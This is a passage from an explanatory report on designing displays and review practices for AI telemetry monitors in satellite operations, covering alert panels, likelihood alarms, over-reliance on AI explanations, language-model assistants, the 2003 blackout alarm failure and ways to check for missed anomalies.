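Scatter plots could also confirm an alert. In one case, the average of a regulated voltage had stepped down while its minimum and maximum stayed the same, a change that limit checks are bad at catching. A plot of the averages showed that the flagged orbits had low values and the rest looked normal. An engineer could immediately see what had changed and describe it to a colleague. The neural network flagged only one orbit from this period, and the team thought engineers would probably have ignored that alert as a false alarm.

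Dots on a scatter plot have no dates, however, so a steady drift can look the same as a few unrelated odd orbits. The team also tried a plot over time that coloured each point by its status, with grey for known operations. This plot showed both the trend and the flagged points.

None of this was a controlled experiment. The display and the algorithm changed together, and the paper gives no timings or error counts for the engineers. But the displays would work with either algorithm, so a team doesn't have to choose between them, and Trollope and colleagues recommend having both.

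At first, each report from the neural network replaced the previous one, and the engineers missed being able to look back at earlier ones. The team then stored every score with the threshold in force at the time. Without the threshold, a jump in the score after somebody retuned the monitor could look like a change in the satellite.

### ViDA's feature table and command overlay

ViDA is the German centre's web tool for viewing ATHMoS's results. Del Moro, Lesch and colleagues (2025), in *Three (now four) years into operations for a satellite health monitoring system*, acknowledge that it was often hard to tell why the software had marked a stretch of telemetry. They added a table of the detections in the visible part of the plot. Expanding a row shows which statistical features contributed most to the detection. If the main contributor is the standard deviation, for example, the engineer knows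 to look for wider or narrower swings rather than a higher level.

This makes the alert easier to check, but a feature describes the data, not the state of the satellite. A high average could come from a failing heater, a loose sensor or a hot season.

Engineers can add comments to a row, label it as an eclipse or a manoeuvre, link it to an anomaly report, or reclassify it. Colleagues see these entries, so two people are less likely to investigate the same thing. The entries also build a history for use in later alerts.

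In 2025 the developers were also prototyping an overlay that marks commands on the telemetry plot. The Columbus controllers said they can't always tell whether a command succeeded. The software could help with this kind of problem because it matches each command with the satellite's acknowledgement. The team had loaded about ten years of commands for each of two satellites but had not yet turned on regular loading of new commands, so the overlay was more useful for past cases than for new alerts.

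A spacecraft can receive thousands of commands a day, too many to draw, so the developers were adding filters. Filters also help engineers avoid mistaking a coincidence for a cause. At 3,000 commands a day, the average gap is about 30 seconds, so almost any change in the telemetry will come just after a command. Showing only commands to the affected unit would remove most of these coincidences, but it would also hide a command to one unit that disturbs another, so engineers need a way to turn the filter off.

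*Innovating Space Operations with AI* (Policella, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that searches past telemetry for similar cases. Engineers define a "signature" to search for, such as an on-board event with no matching command. A search for that signature would find times when equipment reconfigured itself without being told to. The tool can also suggest other parameters that behaved differently just before each match. Users at ESA and the German centre did not want another application, so the developers built the tool into the viewers these users already had.

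### A panel for a drifting battery temperature

Suppose a satellite has two batteries, and the temperature of each normally cycles between 12 and 16 °C on every orbit. On 23 March the AI monitor flags the first battery. Its temperature now cycles between 14 and 18 °C, well below the upper limit of 25 °C. A useful panel might look like this:

| Part of the panel | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Heading | Battery 1 temperature: average up 2 °C since 3 March, still rising |
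| Raw signal | All readings for 60 days, with the time of the latest one |
| Usual range | 12 to 16 °C, with the same weeks of last year drawn behind |
| What changed | Average, minimum and maximum all up 2 °C; size of the swing unchanged |
| Distance to the limit | 7 °C, or about 70 days at the present rate |
| Commands and events | Charging current raised on 2 March for both batteries |
| Related parameters | Battery 2 temperature unchanged; battery 1 heater on for 30 minutes per orbit, previously 20 |
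| Similar cases | June 2024: battery 1 warmed by 3 °C because a heater switched off late |
| Record on this parameter | Nine alerts in two years: one anomaly, six closed as normal, two unresolved |

The heading describes the change without giving a cause or a score. "Battery anomaly, 97 per cent" would be shorter, but it would give the engineer a conclusion before any evidence, and the figure would probably measure only how unusual the data are.

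The engineer first looks at the raw signal and sees a smooth rise, with no gap or sudden jump that would suggest bad data. Last year's curve is flat in the same weeks, so the season is an unlikely cause. The change in charging current fits the date very well, and an engineer in a hurry might accept that explanation and close the alert, but the second battery received the same command and has not warmed. The old case suggests looking at the heater, which is now on for 50% longer than before. The engineer opens an anomaly report. With 70 days left, nobody has to be woken up, although the temperature may not keep rising at a steady rate if a part is failing.

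Without the row for related parameters, the panel would have made the wrong explanation more convincing. Showing the most recent command next to the temperature helps only if the engineer can also see data that could contradict the explanation the command suggests.

The scale of the plot can also hide a change or exaggerate it. On an axis from 0 to 30 °C, a drift of 2 °C takes up less than 7 per cent of the height and is easy to miss. If the software stretches every plot to fill the window, a change of one sensor step looks serious. Showing one plot scaled to the usual range and a small one that includes the limits would avoid both problems.

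The panel also needs a way to leave an alert open. If the only choices are "normal" and "anomaly", an engineer who is unsure will probably pick "normal". A third choice, to keep watching until a set date, would have suited the first odd readings from the loose thermistor on Sentinel-3A.

All this is for an engineer with time to investigate. A controller in the middle of a ten-minute pass needs much less information, mainly which value is out of limits, whether it is still changing and which procedure applies.

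A list of alerts needs its own layout. EUMETSAT's weekly report opens with a table that shows the number of flagged orbits for each parameter and links to the plots. Shading marks cases where the monitor flagged three or more parameters on the same orbit, which may point to a common cause. Plots with no flags are collapsed, but an engineer can open them.

### Alerts that show how likely a fault is

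Most alarms are binary, either on or off. A likelihood alarm has at least one more threshold, so weak evidence produces an amber warning and strong evidence a red alarm. Soft and hard limits also come in two levels, but they show how far a value has gone rather than how likely a fault is.

The idea goes back to *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988). Participants tracked a target and judged whether four numbers on a display contained a signal. Likelihood alarms improved how they divided their attention and did not necessarily add to their load, but the study had only four participants.

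*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) reports a larger trial with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did sums to order chemicals while an alarm system checked a container every eight seconds. Half of them had a binary alarm. The other half had a likelihood alarm that responded to the same containers but split its alerts into 52 warnings and 16 red alarms per 100 containers. Fourteen of the red alarms were real. In each half, only some people could click to see the raw data before deciding.

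| Response | Binary alarm | Amber warning | Red alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No raw data: acted on the alert | About two-thirds | 31% | 99% |
| Raw data available: acted without checking | 1% | 1% | 63% |
| Raw data available: checked first | 92% | 92% | 37% |

People with the likelihood alarm made fewer wrong decisions when they had no raw data. When raw data was available, both groups made equally few wrong decisions, but the likelihood group completed more orders correctly, so the alarm saved time for people who could check an alert but did not make their decisions more accurate.

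Telemetry engineers can usually check an alert. They should be careful about saving time as these participants did, by acting on most red alarms without checking them, because they could switch off a healthy unit. Using the alarm levels to decide which alert to look at first would be safer. Checking was also unrealistically easy in the trial, where one click brought up a picture that settled the question.

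Other results are mixed. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found no benefit from three levels over two. Wiczorek and Manzey object that those levels showed the distance between aircraft, which is not really a likelihood. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) found the fewest wrong decisions with four stages (including the stage with no alert) and the most with a binary alarm.

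The same Berlin laboratory later added a high-threshold binary alarm to the comparison, and this time nobody could check the raw data. The new alarm was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for the usual low-threshold binary alarm. People who used it missed fewer faults than any other group, even though the alarm itself missed the most, because they acted on nearly every alarm it gave. With the four-stage system, 10 of 14 people ignored most of the weakest warnings and half treated the two strongest levels alike, which more or less turned it back into a binary alarm. A team that wants to add colours should probably first check whether its threshold is too low.

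### What a percentage means

A red alarm in the Berlin experiments could be right 14 times out of 16 because about three in ten containers were faulty. Anomalies in telemetry are much rarer. The invented monitor produces 14,000 scores a day, and only one is anomalous. Suppose a score that passes its strict setting triggers a red alarm, and a score that passes only the sensitive setting triggers an amber warning.

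| Level | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.80 | 7 | About 10% |
| Amber | 0.18 | 133 | About 1 in 740 |

Labelling the red alerts "likely fault" would be wrong nine times out of ten, and engineers would soon learn to ignore the amber ones. Separating the levels is still useful, because a red alert is about 75 times as likely to be real as an amber one, but the labels have to match how often alerts at each level are real on that satellite.

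A stated confidence helps when it reflects how often similar alerts have turned out to be real, and when a different number would change what the engineer does. It misleads when it measures something else, as ATHMoS's novelty score does. If only a tenth of the alerts that score 95 per cent are anomalies, an engineer who reads the score as a probability overestimates the chance of an anomaly by a factor of more than nine. A phrase such as "higher than on any orbit in the past year" is harder to misread.

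The monitor's record on a parameter is better shown as counts than as a percentage, because the number of alerts is often small. A record of six alerts with no anomalies would appear as 0 per cent, though it would occur about one time in 20 even if 39 per cent of such alerts were real.

Those counts also depend on the engineers' verdicts. If the early flags on the Sentinel-3A thermistor had reached the team, the panel would probably have shown a growing list of alerts closed as normal, and each one would have made the next easier to dismiss. "Closed as normal" is therefore a more accurate label than "false alarm", and a link to the reason lets the next engineer disagree with the verdict.

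### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

Explaining an alert may not help operators notice when it is wrong, since in most experiments on AI advice, explanations have not helped people catch the AI's mistakes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier studies in which explanations made people accept the AI's answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have done alone. The mere presence of an explanation may increase trust, or it may fix people's attention on the answer it supports. A note that the battery's warming is "consistent with the new charging schedule" could easily have this effect, because it is plausible and gives the engineer a reason to stop checking.

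Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide whether to check an AI's explanation based on the effort involved. In many earlier studies, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. To check an AI's account of a reading passage, for example, people had to read the passage. The researchers ran five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance. In hard mazes, where working alone took much more effort, explanations reduced it. Over-reliance also fell when explanations were easier to follow and when people earned more for a correct answer.

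Deciding whether to check an assistant's proposed cause involves the same trade-off as deciding whether to look at a quiet parameter. Suppose the proposed cause is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and following a wrong cause wastes two hours. A check then saves an expected six minutes. Few engineers would spend ten minutes on it, but many would spend one. Linking the statement "the heater is on for longer" to the plot of the heater current can shorten the check to a minute, while three more sentences of explanation would lengthen it.

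Mazes suit the theory unusually well because anyone can follow a proposed route and see whether it runs into a wall. In telemetry, an explanation of what changed is nearly as easy to check, since the engineer can see, for example, that the average rose on 3 March. An explanation of why it changed is much harder to check, and people who agree with the first explanation can be too ready to accept the second. The maze results therefore don't show that explanations of causes are safe.

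Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice, for instance by delaying the explanation or having them record their own judgement first. In a study that Vasconcelos and colleagues cite, such measures made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept correct advice. People also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

An operator can rate an explanation as very clear and still follow it to the wrong conclusion, which is a problem for teams that choose an interface by asking users what they think of it. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, analysed 25 recent studies in depth and found that only seven dealt with explainability. Some of those seven measured it by asking operators to rate it. Only three of the 25 involved users in both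 design and assessment.

### Language-model assistants

Language models can now write the explanation. ESA's Engi assistant helps engineers investigate incidents at ground stations, the antenna sites that communicate with spacecraft. It works on incident reports, logs, emails and chats rather than satellite telemetry, but its users have much the same problem as an engineer with an unexplained alert.

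The software that Policella and colleagues describe answers a question by picking a suitable collection of documents, narrowing it by details such as the station or date, and discarding documents that seem irrelevant. A language model then writes an answer from the remaining documents, and a second model checks whether they support it. The engineer can see the sources on the same page as the answer. These steps should reduce hallucination, in which a model invents facts, but they can't catch a mistake in the documents themselves, such as an old report that blamed the wrong part.

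A list of similar past incidents is always on display, as a table or a heat map. Engineers insisted on this because they wanted to verify their conclusions without searching through hundreds or thousands of old cases. It is a good feature, and it fits the idea that people check more when checking takes little effort.

Engi's system also proposes a category of cause for each new incident. One of its two methods finds the most similar past incidents and picks the most common category among them. If seven of the ten nearest cases were power-supply faults, it proposes the power supply. The engineer sees a list of similar incidents, which may come from the same search. If it does, its agreement with the proposal may reassure the engineer but adds very little evidence. This method can't propose a cause that has never occurred before. To test the proposal, the engineer has to check information outside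 the list, such as the station's own logs.

In 2025 the developers were still working to reduce hallucination, and users at ESA and the German centre were still testing the answers.

Newer systems work on telemetry directly. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System* (Di, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents SpaceHMchat, an assistant that identifies what a spacecraft's power system is doing, runs anomaly detectors, names the likely fault and searches documents for what to do about it. The researchers tested it with data from a replica power system into which they introduced 17 types of fault.

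Some of the model's answers are easier to check than others. The model identifies the operating state by following a decision tree written by people, and it prints every step. For example, it first checks whether the solar panel voltage is above 1 volt, and if so records that the satellite is in sunlight. An engineer can compare each step with the telemetry in seconds. The model names faults using patterns learned from past cases and gives a reason in words. That reason may be right, but the engineer has no list of thresholds to compare it with.

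In the reported results, the assistant correctly identified the operating state every time and located faults with over 90 per cent precision. The figure of over 99 per cent for anomaly detection measures how often it successfully called the detection software, not how often it found the anomaly.

Di and colleagues reject a fully autonomous design and keep people in control. They also want junior assistants to get results by asking questions, without having to understand the underlying methods, so that experts can concentrate on hard cases. This would save a great deal of expert time, but if nearly one diagnosis in ten is wrong, somebody has to recognise the wrong ones, and a junior assistant who doesn't know the method is badly placed to do so. The accuracy figures measure only the software, so they don't show how often its users would catch a mistake.

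Other teams want help with documents more than with telemetry. *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (2026) names the German centre as one place where such help could be useful, because its operators have to work through large amounts of technical data and react quickly to unexpected events.

Sometimes operators can see an explanation only after the software has acted. *AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) describes software for a future lander on an icy moon such as Europa. The lander could communicate with Earth for only about 40 of every 85 hours, and the software would diagnose some faults and recover from them by itself. A display called the Explanation Engine would show operators the software's reasoning and the faults it had detected. Operators would also need to see the readings from before and after a recovery,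 or they would have little basis for deciding whether to undo it.

On the battery panel, a language model could reasonably write two or three sentences below the plots. It might note that the heater has been staying on longer since 3 March, give a late switch-off as one possible cause, and suggest comparing the heater's switching temperature with last month's. Each statement would link to a plot, a command or a report. These links help engineers catch false statements but not omissions. If the summary left out the second battery, the engineer could still blame the charging schedule even if every link was correct. The rows for related parameters and recent commands should therefore stay on the panel whatever the model writes.

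## Keeping operators able to catch what the monitor misses

When a monitor raises no alert, there may be no fault, the monitor may have missed one, or it may have stopped working. Most screens look the same in all three cases. Designers can make the screen show whether the monitor is working, but no screen can point to a fault that a working monitor has missed, so someone has to check the data even when there is no alert.

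### How an Ohio control room lost its alarms

Shortly before a blackout spread across parts of the United States and Canada on 14 August 2003, operators at the Ohio power company FirstEnergy worked for almost an hour and a half without knowing they had no alarms. The official inquiry report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004), reconstructs the sequence.

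| Time | What happened | What reached the operators |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | No further alarms |
| 14:27 | A major line touches a tree, trips and reconnects | A phone call from a neighbouring company at 14:32 |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | The main server fails, then the backup | Nothing; automatic pages go to IT staff |
| 15:05 | A second major line fails | Nothing |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server | Nothing; the alarms are still frozen |
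| 15:32 | A third major line fails | Calls about voltage spikes from 15:35 |
| 15:41 | The line that tripped at 14:27 fails for good | Another call from the neighbouring company at 15:45 |

At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm, an operator told the IT staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers". *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a separate report by NERC, which sets North American grid standards, puts the delay at more than 90 minutes.

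Most of the system was still collecting valid measurements and passing them on to neighbouring companies. FirstEnergy's operators could have found the failed lines by checking their displays manually, but they had no reason to try. Some paper charts in the control room had gone flat because the pens kept repeating the last valid reading, and the inquiry found no sign that anyone noticed.

The silence also led operators to reject good information. When the neighbouring company phoned a second time about the 14:27 trip, the operator replied that there had been no alarms, so there was no problem. Later, as power plants called in, an operator thought the trouble must be on somebody else's system because "I'm not showing anything".

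The three lines failed because they touched overgrown trees, so working alarms would not have saved them. But the inquiry's modelling indicates that cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept another major line in service. Operators can consider that option only if they know there is an emergency.

Control rooms still lose their monitoring software fairly often. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 such events in 2024, 27 of them with a complete loss of monitoring or control, though none cut off customers. From 2020 to 2024 the average outage lasted 77 minutes, and software problems were the main cause. The systems were available 99.992 per cent of the time, equivalent to about 42 minutes of outage a year. These figures cover only failures that people noticed and reported. In hospitals, a 2016 analysis quoted in *Where Does Responsibility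 Lie?* found that malfunctions in decision-support software were widespread and that existing checks were too weak to catch them before they reached users.

### What the screen has to show

A long silence can itself be a warning. If alerts arrive independently at an average rate r, the chance of none in a time t is

P(no alerts) = e^(−r × t)

A console that normally gets one alarm every ten minutes has about a 1 in 6,600 chance of going 88 minutes without one, so a simple timer could have warned the operators. But an AI monitor that gives one alert a week has about a 65 per cent chance of giving none in any three-day period, even when it works perfectly. The fewer alerts a monitor gives, the less operators can learn from its silence, so the screen has to show the monitor's condition separately from its alerts.

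A flat line can mean a steady temperature or a dead data feed, so every plot should show the time of its latest measurement. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) suggests checking for values that haven't updated within a set time, lie outside a prescribed range or were entered by hand, and marking them with colours or flags. A satellite's readings age between passes, so the software should mark them as stale only if they are older than the last pass. The screen should also show when the monitor last scored the data. ATHMoS runs once a day, so an empty alert list at noon may not cover anything that happened that morning.

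A lack of alarms also doesn't show that a parameter is normal if the monitor doesn't cover it. On the afternoon of the blackout, the regional grid coordinator received a signal that breakers had opened on the line that failed at 15:05. Nobody had yet set up its software to infer the loss of the line from that signal, and the coordinator learned of the loss that evening.

Some gaps are much harder to spot. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* describes a hospital alert for patients prescribed two blood thinners. The alert never appeared when one was a tablet and the other an injection, because its settings ignored duplicates taken in different ways. That setting makes sense for a shampoo and a tablet with the same ingredient, but not for blood thinners. A telemetry screen should therefore list the parameters the monitor covers, those it doesn't, and those whose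 alerts a rule is currently suppressing.

A heartbeat is a signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. If the signal stops, a separate program warns the operators. The grid standard *TOP-010-1* requires control rooms to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm software fails, and NERC adds that this monitor must not fail at the same time.

FirstEnergy's servers sent automatic warnings only to IT staff, who didn't tell the operators. After the restart at 15:08, diagnostics showed every expected process running while the alarms stayed frozen. A better heartbeat check would test the whole path from data to console. Every few minutes, software could feed an abnormal value for a dummy parameter into the monitor and check that an alert reaches the operator's screen.

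Even with a heartbeat, operators have no alerts until somebody repairs the monitor, so ordinary limit checks should keep running on separate software and preferably a separate computer. A second copy of the same program isn't enough. When FirstEnergy's main server failed, the stalled alarm program moved to the backup and brought that down too. Shared equipment is another risk. NERC describes a company that lost all monitoring and control because it misconfigured the time signal while replacing a clock.

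The independent check also has to cover on-off states. The line that failed at 15:05 was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load, so an overload alarm would not have gone off. Its open breakers were the useful sign of the failure.

All this fits on one line at the top of the screen: "Data to 10:42. Last scored 10:45. 962 parameters covered, 12 held back until 14:00, 26 not covered. Test alert received 10:40. Limit checks running." The monitor can still miss a fault when every item on that line is normal.

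### Scheduled scans and random samples

The simplest way to keep people looking at unflagged data is to schedule reviews in which an engineer goes through a fixed list of plots and records a verdict on each. Cervical screening offers useful evidence on this kind of work, because laboratory staff search for rare abnormal cells on slides that are nearly all normal, and many laboratories re-examine slides first read as negative.

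*Technological advances* (Castanon, 2020) describes how British laboratories came to recheck every negative slide for about 60 seconds. Guidance recommended this over rechecking 10 per cent of negatives at full speed because it was as good at preventing misses. A telemetry team can check every plot daily only for a short list of parameters, such as the 20 whose failure could end the mission.

For the other parameters, software can pick unflagged windows at random and require the operator to judge each one. Tavares compared three ways of finding abnormal smears that routine screening had missed, using about 6,100 smears (inferred from the percentages). A quick look at every smear found 132, a review of a random tenth found 7, and a review of smears chosen by clinical risk found 32. A random tenth contains only about a tenth of the misses, however careful the reviewer is.

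Targeted checks found more than random ones, so a telemetry team could target windows that scored just below the alert threshold or came soon after a manoeuvre. It should still choose some windows at random, because a purely targeted sample distorts the estimate of how much the monitor misses overall.

Scans and samples both easily become a formality. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, cite a trial in which people rechecking negative slides caught only 30 per cent of the abnormal ones, and none of those with more serious changes. American laboratories that relied on rechecks mostly reported catching well over 95 per cent of abnormal slides, while large blinded studies found that the figure was about 80 per cent. Reviewers probably don't expect to find much when they know that somebody has already passed every slide, and the same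 applies to an engineer who knows that the monitor has passed every window.

Limits on pace may help a little by stopping people from rushing, but they can't make people expect to find something. *Informatics applied to cytology* gives an American limit of 12.5 slides an hour for ordinary screening, or nearly five minutes per slide. The European Union lets airport staff inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over that time.

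Welsh screening laboratories introduced computer-assisted reading in 2012, and Castanon reports that staff then had to check only about 20 per cent of the samples the software classed as negative. If the software missed something in the unchecked samples, staff would learn of it only from a later test or an illness.

### Judging before seeing the monitor's answer

Engineers can also record their own verdict on a plot before they see the monitor's. Similar measures have made people warier of AI advice, whether it was right or wrong.

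Renshaw's group used a large-scale version of this method at a Montreal hospital, with people making both judgements. For each of 51,792 slides, one screener took a quick look and left no marks, and another then examined the slide fully without knowing the first verdict. The laboratory compared the two verdicts, and a pathologist settled any case that either screener had called abnormal. The full examination caught 85 per cent of abnormal slides in the first eight months and 88 per cent in the next eight, but individual screeners' rates ranged from 64 to 100 per cent.

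This method also shows how good the quick look is, because abnormal slides are mixed in with the normal ones and nobody has labelled them. If h is the share of known abnormal slides that the quick look catches, then

corrected miss rate = apparent miss rate / h

A telemetry team could do the same by hiding the monitor's flags and mixing flagged windows with unflagged ones. Suppose engineers find misses that amount to 4 per cent of all anomalies, but recognise only half of the anomalies the monitor flagged. Doubling the miss rate to correct for this gives 8 per cent. The true rate may well be higher, because the missed anomalies are probably harder to recognise.

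The Montreal screeners typically spent 15 to 30 minutes a day on about 20 slides, or 45 to 90 seconds each. A similar pace would suit a daily sample of telemetry windows, but a team shouldn't delay an urgent alert to get an independent opinion. The main danger is that an engineer writes "normal" every time, which will nearly always be correct. The flagged windows hidden in the sample expose this habit, as long as the software doesn't show the monitor's answer until the engineer has saved a verdict.

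### Inserted test cases

Airports have used inserted test cases for years. The X-ray system adds a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the item was a test. If it was, the screener has to check the bag again without the added image. The test images measure screeners' performance. They also make threats appear more often, which matters because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear.

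In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of records from one European airport, covering 1,199,838 test images shown to 728 screeners. The images were inserted at a target rate of 2.9 per cent of bags. They compared screeners' scores on the images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the images had nearly 50 per cent better odds of passing a covert test.

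The scores were also too high. Screeners found 79 per cent of the items in covert tests but a higher share of the inserted images, some of which look artificial. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, airport screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic. The airport data show that the scores predict performance, but not how much the images help people find real threats, because the data include no comparison with screeners who saw no test images.

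A team can learn little about an individual engineer from one test case a day. At the airport, each screener had to be tested on about 100 images before 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than chance. By the last six months, the number had risen to 189 because nearly everyone was scoring high. Screeners may have improved or learned to recognise the images, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year.

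At the airport's rate, an engineer who reviews 30 telemetry windows a day would see about one test case a day and need more than five months to reach 100. Five engineers together would reach 100 in about five weeks, which is more practical for judging the team. Reviewing a test case takes only a minute, but somebody has to keep making new ones.

Recordings of real past faults would be more convincing than a drift drawn onto a normal plot, though experienced engineers may remember the faults. Test cases belong only in the review queue, never on a live console, where somebody could send a command to fix a fault that doesn't exist. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see threats only as test images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates it contains no test image. At least two Welsh laboratories checked their second looks in a similar way, by mixing known abnormal slides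 in with the negatives.

### Going back to manual for a while

A team can also hide the AI monitor's output for a set time and have engineers work from the raw telemetry, with the limit checks still on. The monitor keeps running in the background, and the engineers compare their findings with its alerts afterwards.

Parasuraman's gauge experiment gives some support for this, because people who were used to software with constant reliability caught more failures after the experimenters switched it off. The experiment ended there, so it doesn't show whether people would have stayed more alert after the software was switched back on.

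A manual session can also show whether the displays are good enough for operators to work without alerts. The blackout inquiry noted that without alarms, operators would have had to scan many displays repeatedly and would have struggled to find the relevant ones. FirstEnergy's control room also had no wall map of the grid, which might have shown where lines had failed. It is better to find such problems during a quiet period than during a failure, which is also a reason to rehearse failures in training.

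One session can cover only a small part of the satellite, since 50 parameters from the power system would take 50 minutes at a minute each. If the team always picks a quiet day and the same 50 plots, engineers will learn to get through the session without thinking much. They may also look less carefully if they know the monitor's alerts will appear an hour later, so each engineer should record a verdict before seeing them.

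### Adjusting alerts to the operator's load

Some researchers want software to send people fewer alerts when they are busy. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose this for sailors who watch for cyberattacks on a submarine. Their system would estimate the sailors' workload from data the vessel already records, so it would not need the body sensors that earlier attempts used to measure heart rate or brain activity. It would assume a high load if the crew was tracking more than 15 other vessels, for example, or had manoeuvred three or more times in the past hour. Software would then handle more of the low-value alerts itself and send people only the most important ones.

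The researchers have not shown that it works. They call their central claim, that data about the surroundings can predict how well people review alerts, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". The claim is plausible because nurses respond more slowly when they feel busy, but the thresholds still need calibrating against real performance.

The design could also worsen over-reliance, because people would leave more to the software just when they had the least time to check it. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge this and require a record of every hidden alert and regular forced reviews of a sample. They also want the software to become more cautious when outside connections make an attack more likely, however busy the crew is.

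They list spacecraft operations as another possible use. Controllers are busiest during a manoeuvre, which is also when a new fault may appear. Before letting software reroute any alerts, a satellite team could test the idea by recording what else was going on each time an engineer reviewed a test case, then checking whether engineers missed more test cases during busy periods.

### What half an hour a day can find

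Suppose a team has 30 minutes a day to review unflagged data and spends one minute on each window. It can review 30 windows a day, or 7,500 in a year of 250 working days. The hypothetical monitor produces about 14,000 scores a day, so the daily sample covers roughly 0.2 per cent of them.

Let q be the share of unflagged windows that contain a missed anomaly, h the share of those an engineer recognises, and n the number of windows reviewed. The chance of finding at least one missed anomaly is

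P(find at least one) = 1 − (1 − q × h)^n

For a 95 per cent chance, n has to be about 3 / (q × h). If engineers recognise half of the missed anomalies they look at, the review takes this long:

| Unflagged windows with an anomaly | Anomalous windows missed per day | Working days for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 140 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14 | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 | 2,000 (8 years) |
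| 1 in 280,000 | 0.05 | 56,000 (over 220 years) |

The last row shows the monitor at its middle setting, where it misses 5 per cent of anomalies. The sample has almost no chance of finding one of those misses, but it can reveal a gross failure within a month, such as a retrained monitor that no longer flags a whole group of faulty sensors.

A year without finding a missed anomaly is also weak evidence that the monitor is good. After checking 7,500 windows, the team could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 1 in 1,250 unflagged windows contained an anomaly, which still allows 11 misses a day. If the monitor catches about one anomaly a day, its miss rate could be as high as 92 per cent. If it caught one a day and missed one a day, the team would still have about a three in four chance of finding nothing all year.

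Engineers can review much more data in the same half hour if they look at longer plots. A plot of one parameter over 60 days covers 840 orbits, and at 30 plots a day the team can review all 1,000 parameters in about seven weeks. The XMM-Newton thermostat drifted for two months before its alarm, so engineers would have seen its plot at least once, though perhaps too early for the change to stand out. A fault that lasts a single orbit would be nearly invisible on such a plot.

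If the half hour must also cover the daily check of the 20 most critical parameters, only ten minutes remain, and checking all the others once would take about five months. Checking the critical parameters every other day would cut that to ten weeks, still slightly too long to guarantee that the thermostat would be checked before it failed.

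## Prototyping the interface

A prototype is a rough version of an interface that a team builds to find problems before it pays for the finished software. It can range from a pencil drawing to a complete monitor running on live telemetry. Oury and Ritter, in *Building Better Interfaces for Remote Autonomous Systems*, advise designers of operations centres to commit effort in steps and to decide where to spend it based on the remaining risks. Over-reliance is a large risk with an AI monitor, and the cheapest prototypes reveal little about it.

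### Sketches and clickable screens

The simplest prototype is a paper drawing of the alert screen. A designer shows an engineer a sketch of the battery panel and asks what they would do next. If the engineer asks for the heater current, the designer can draw in the missing row within a minute. Sketches show whether people have the information they need and understand the labels, but not whether they would notice the alert, because the designer has just put it in front of them.

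Clickable screens, which are linked pictures that respond to a mouse, show whether an engineer can find last year's telemetry curve and how long that takes. But their data are frozen, so they can't test whether the engineer keeps watching while nothing happens.

*A Case for User-Centered Design in Satellite Command and Control* (2021) describes the design of AESOP, an interface meant to work for many different US Air Force satellites. Over nearly three years, the designers worked with over 60 Air Force staff who flew more than 20 satellite missions. They moved from sketches to black-and-white layouts and then to full-colour mock-ups, asking for comments along the way. When they interviewed operators about the first mock-ups, they learned that operators depended heavily on the status of ground equipment, such as the servers that process telemetry. The designers had largely overlooked this,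 so they added it to a workshop a few days later.

A team can start thinking about AI errors while prototyping. In *Wizard of Errors*, Jansen and Colombo (2022) suggest going through the screens and asking what would happen at each step if the AI made each kind of mistake. A telemetry monitor's alert could be false, late or missing. A missing alert has no screen to draw, so the designer has to ask what else would lead the engineer to the fault.

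### A person imitating the AI

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person produces output that participants believe comes from software. This is useful for prototyping a language-model assistant, because nobody can write all its answers in advance. However, people are poor at imitating an AI's mistakes.

Jansen and Colombo asked ten design students to act as an image-recognition system in a smart kitchen. The students watched a video of 12 ingredients going into bowls. For each one they chose either the correct label or one of four kinds of error, and gave a confidence score. They did this twice, aiming for 50 per cent accuracy and then 70 per cent.

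The students mostly made mistakes a person might make, such as confusing salt with sugar, and hardly ever chose an unrelated label. They were also reluctant to make errors at first, and averaged 59 per cent accuracy when the target was 50. They gave correct answers higher confidence scores, whereas a real model's wrong answers can score just as high. This difference would distort a test of over-reliance, because participants could learn to spot wrong answers by their low scores.

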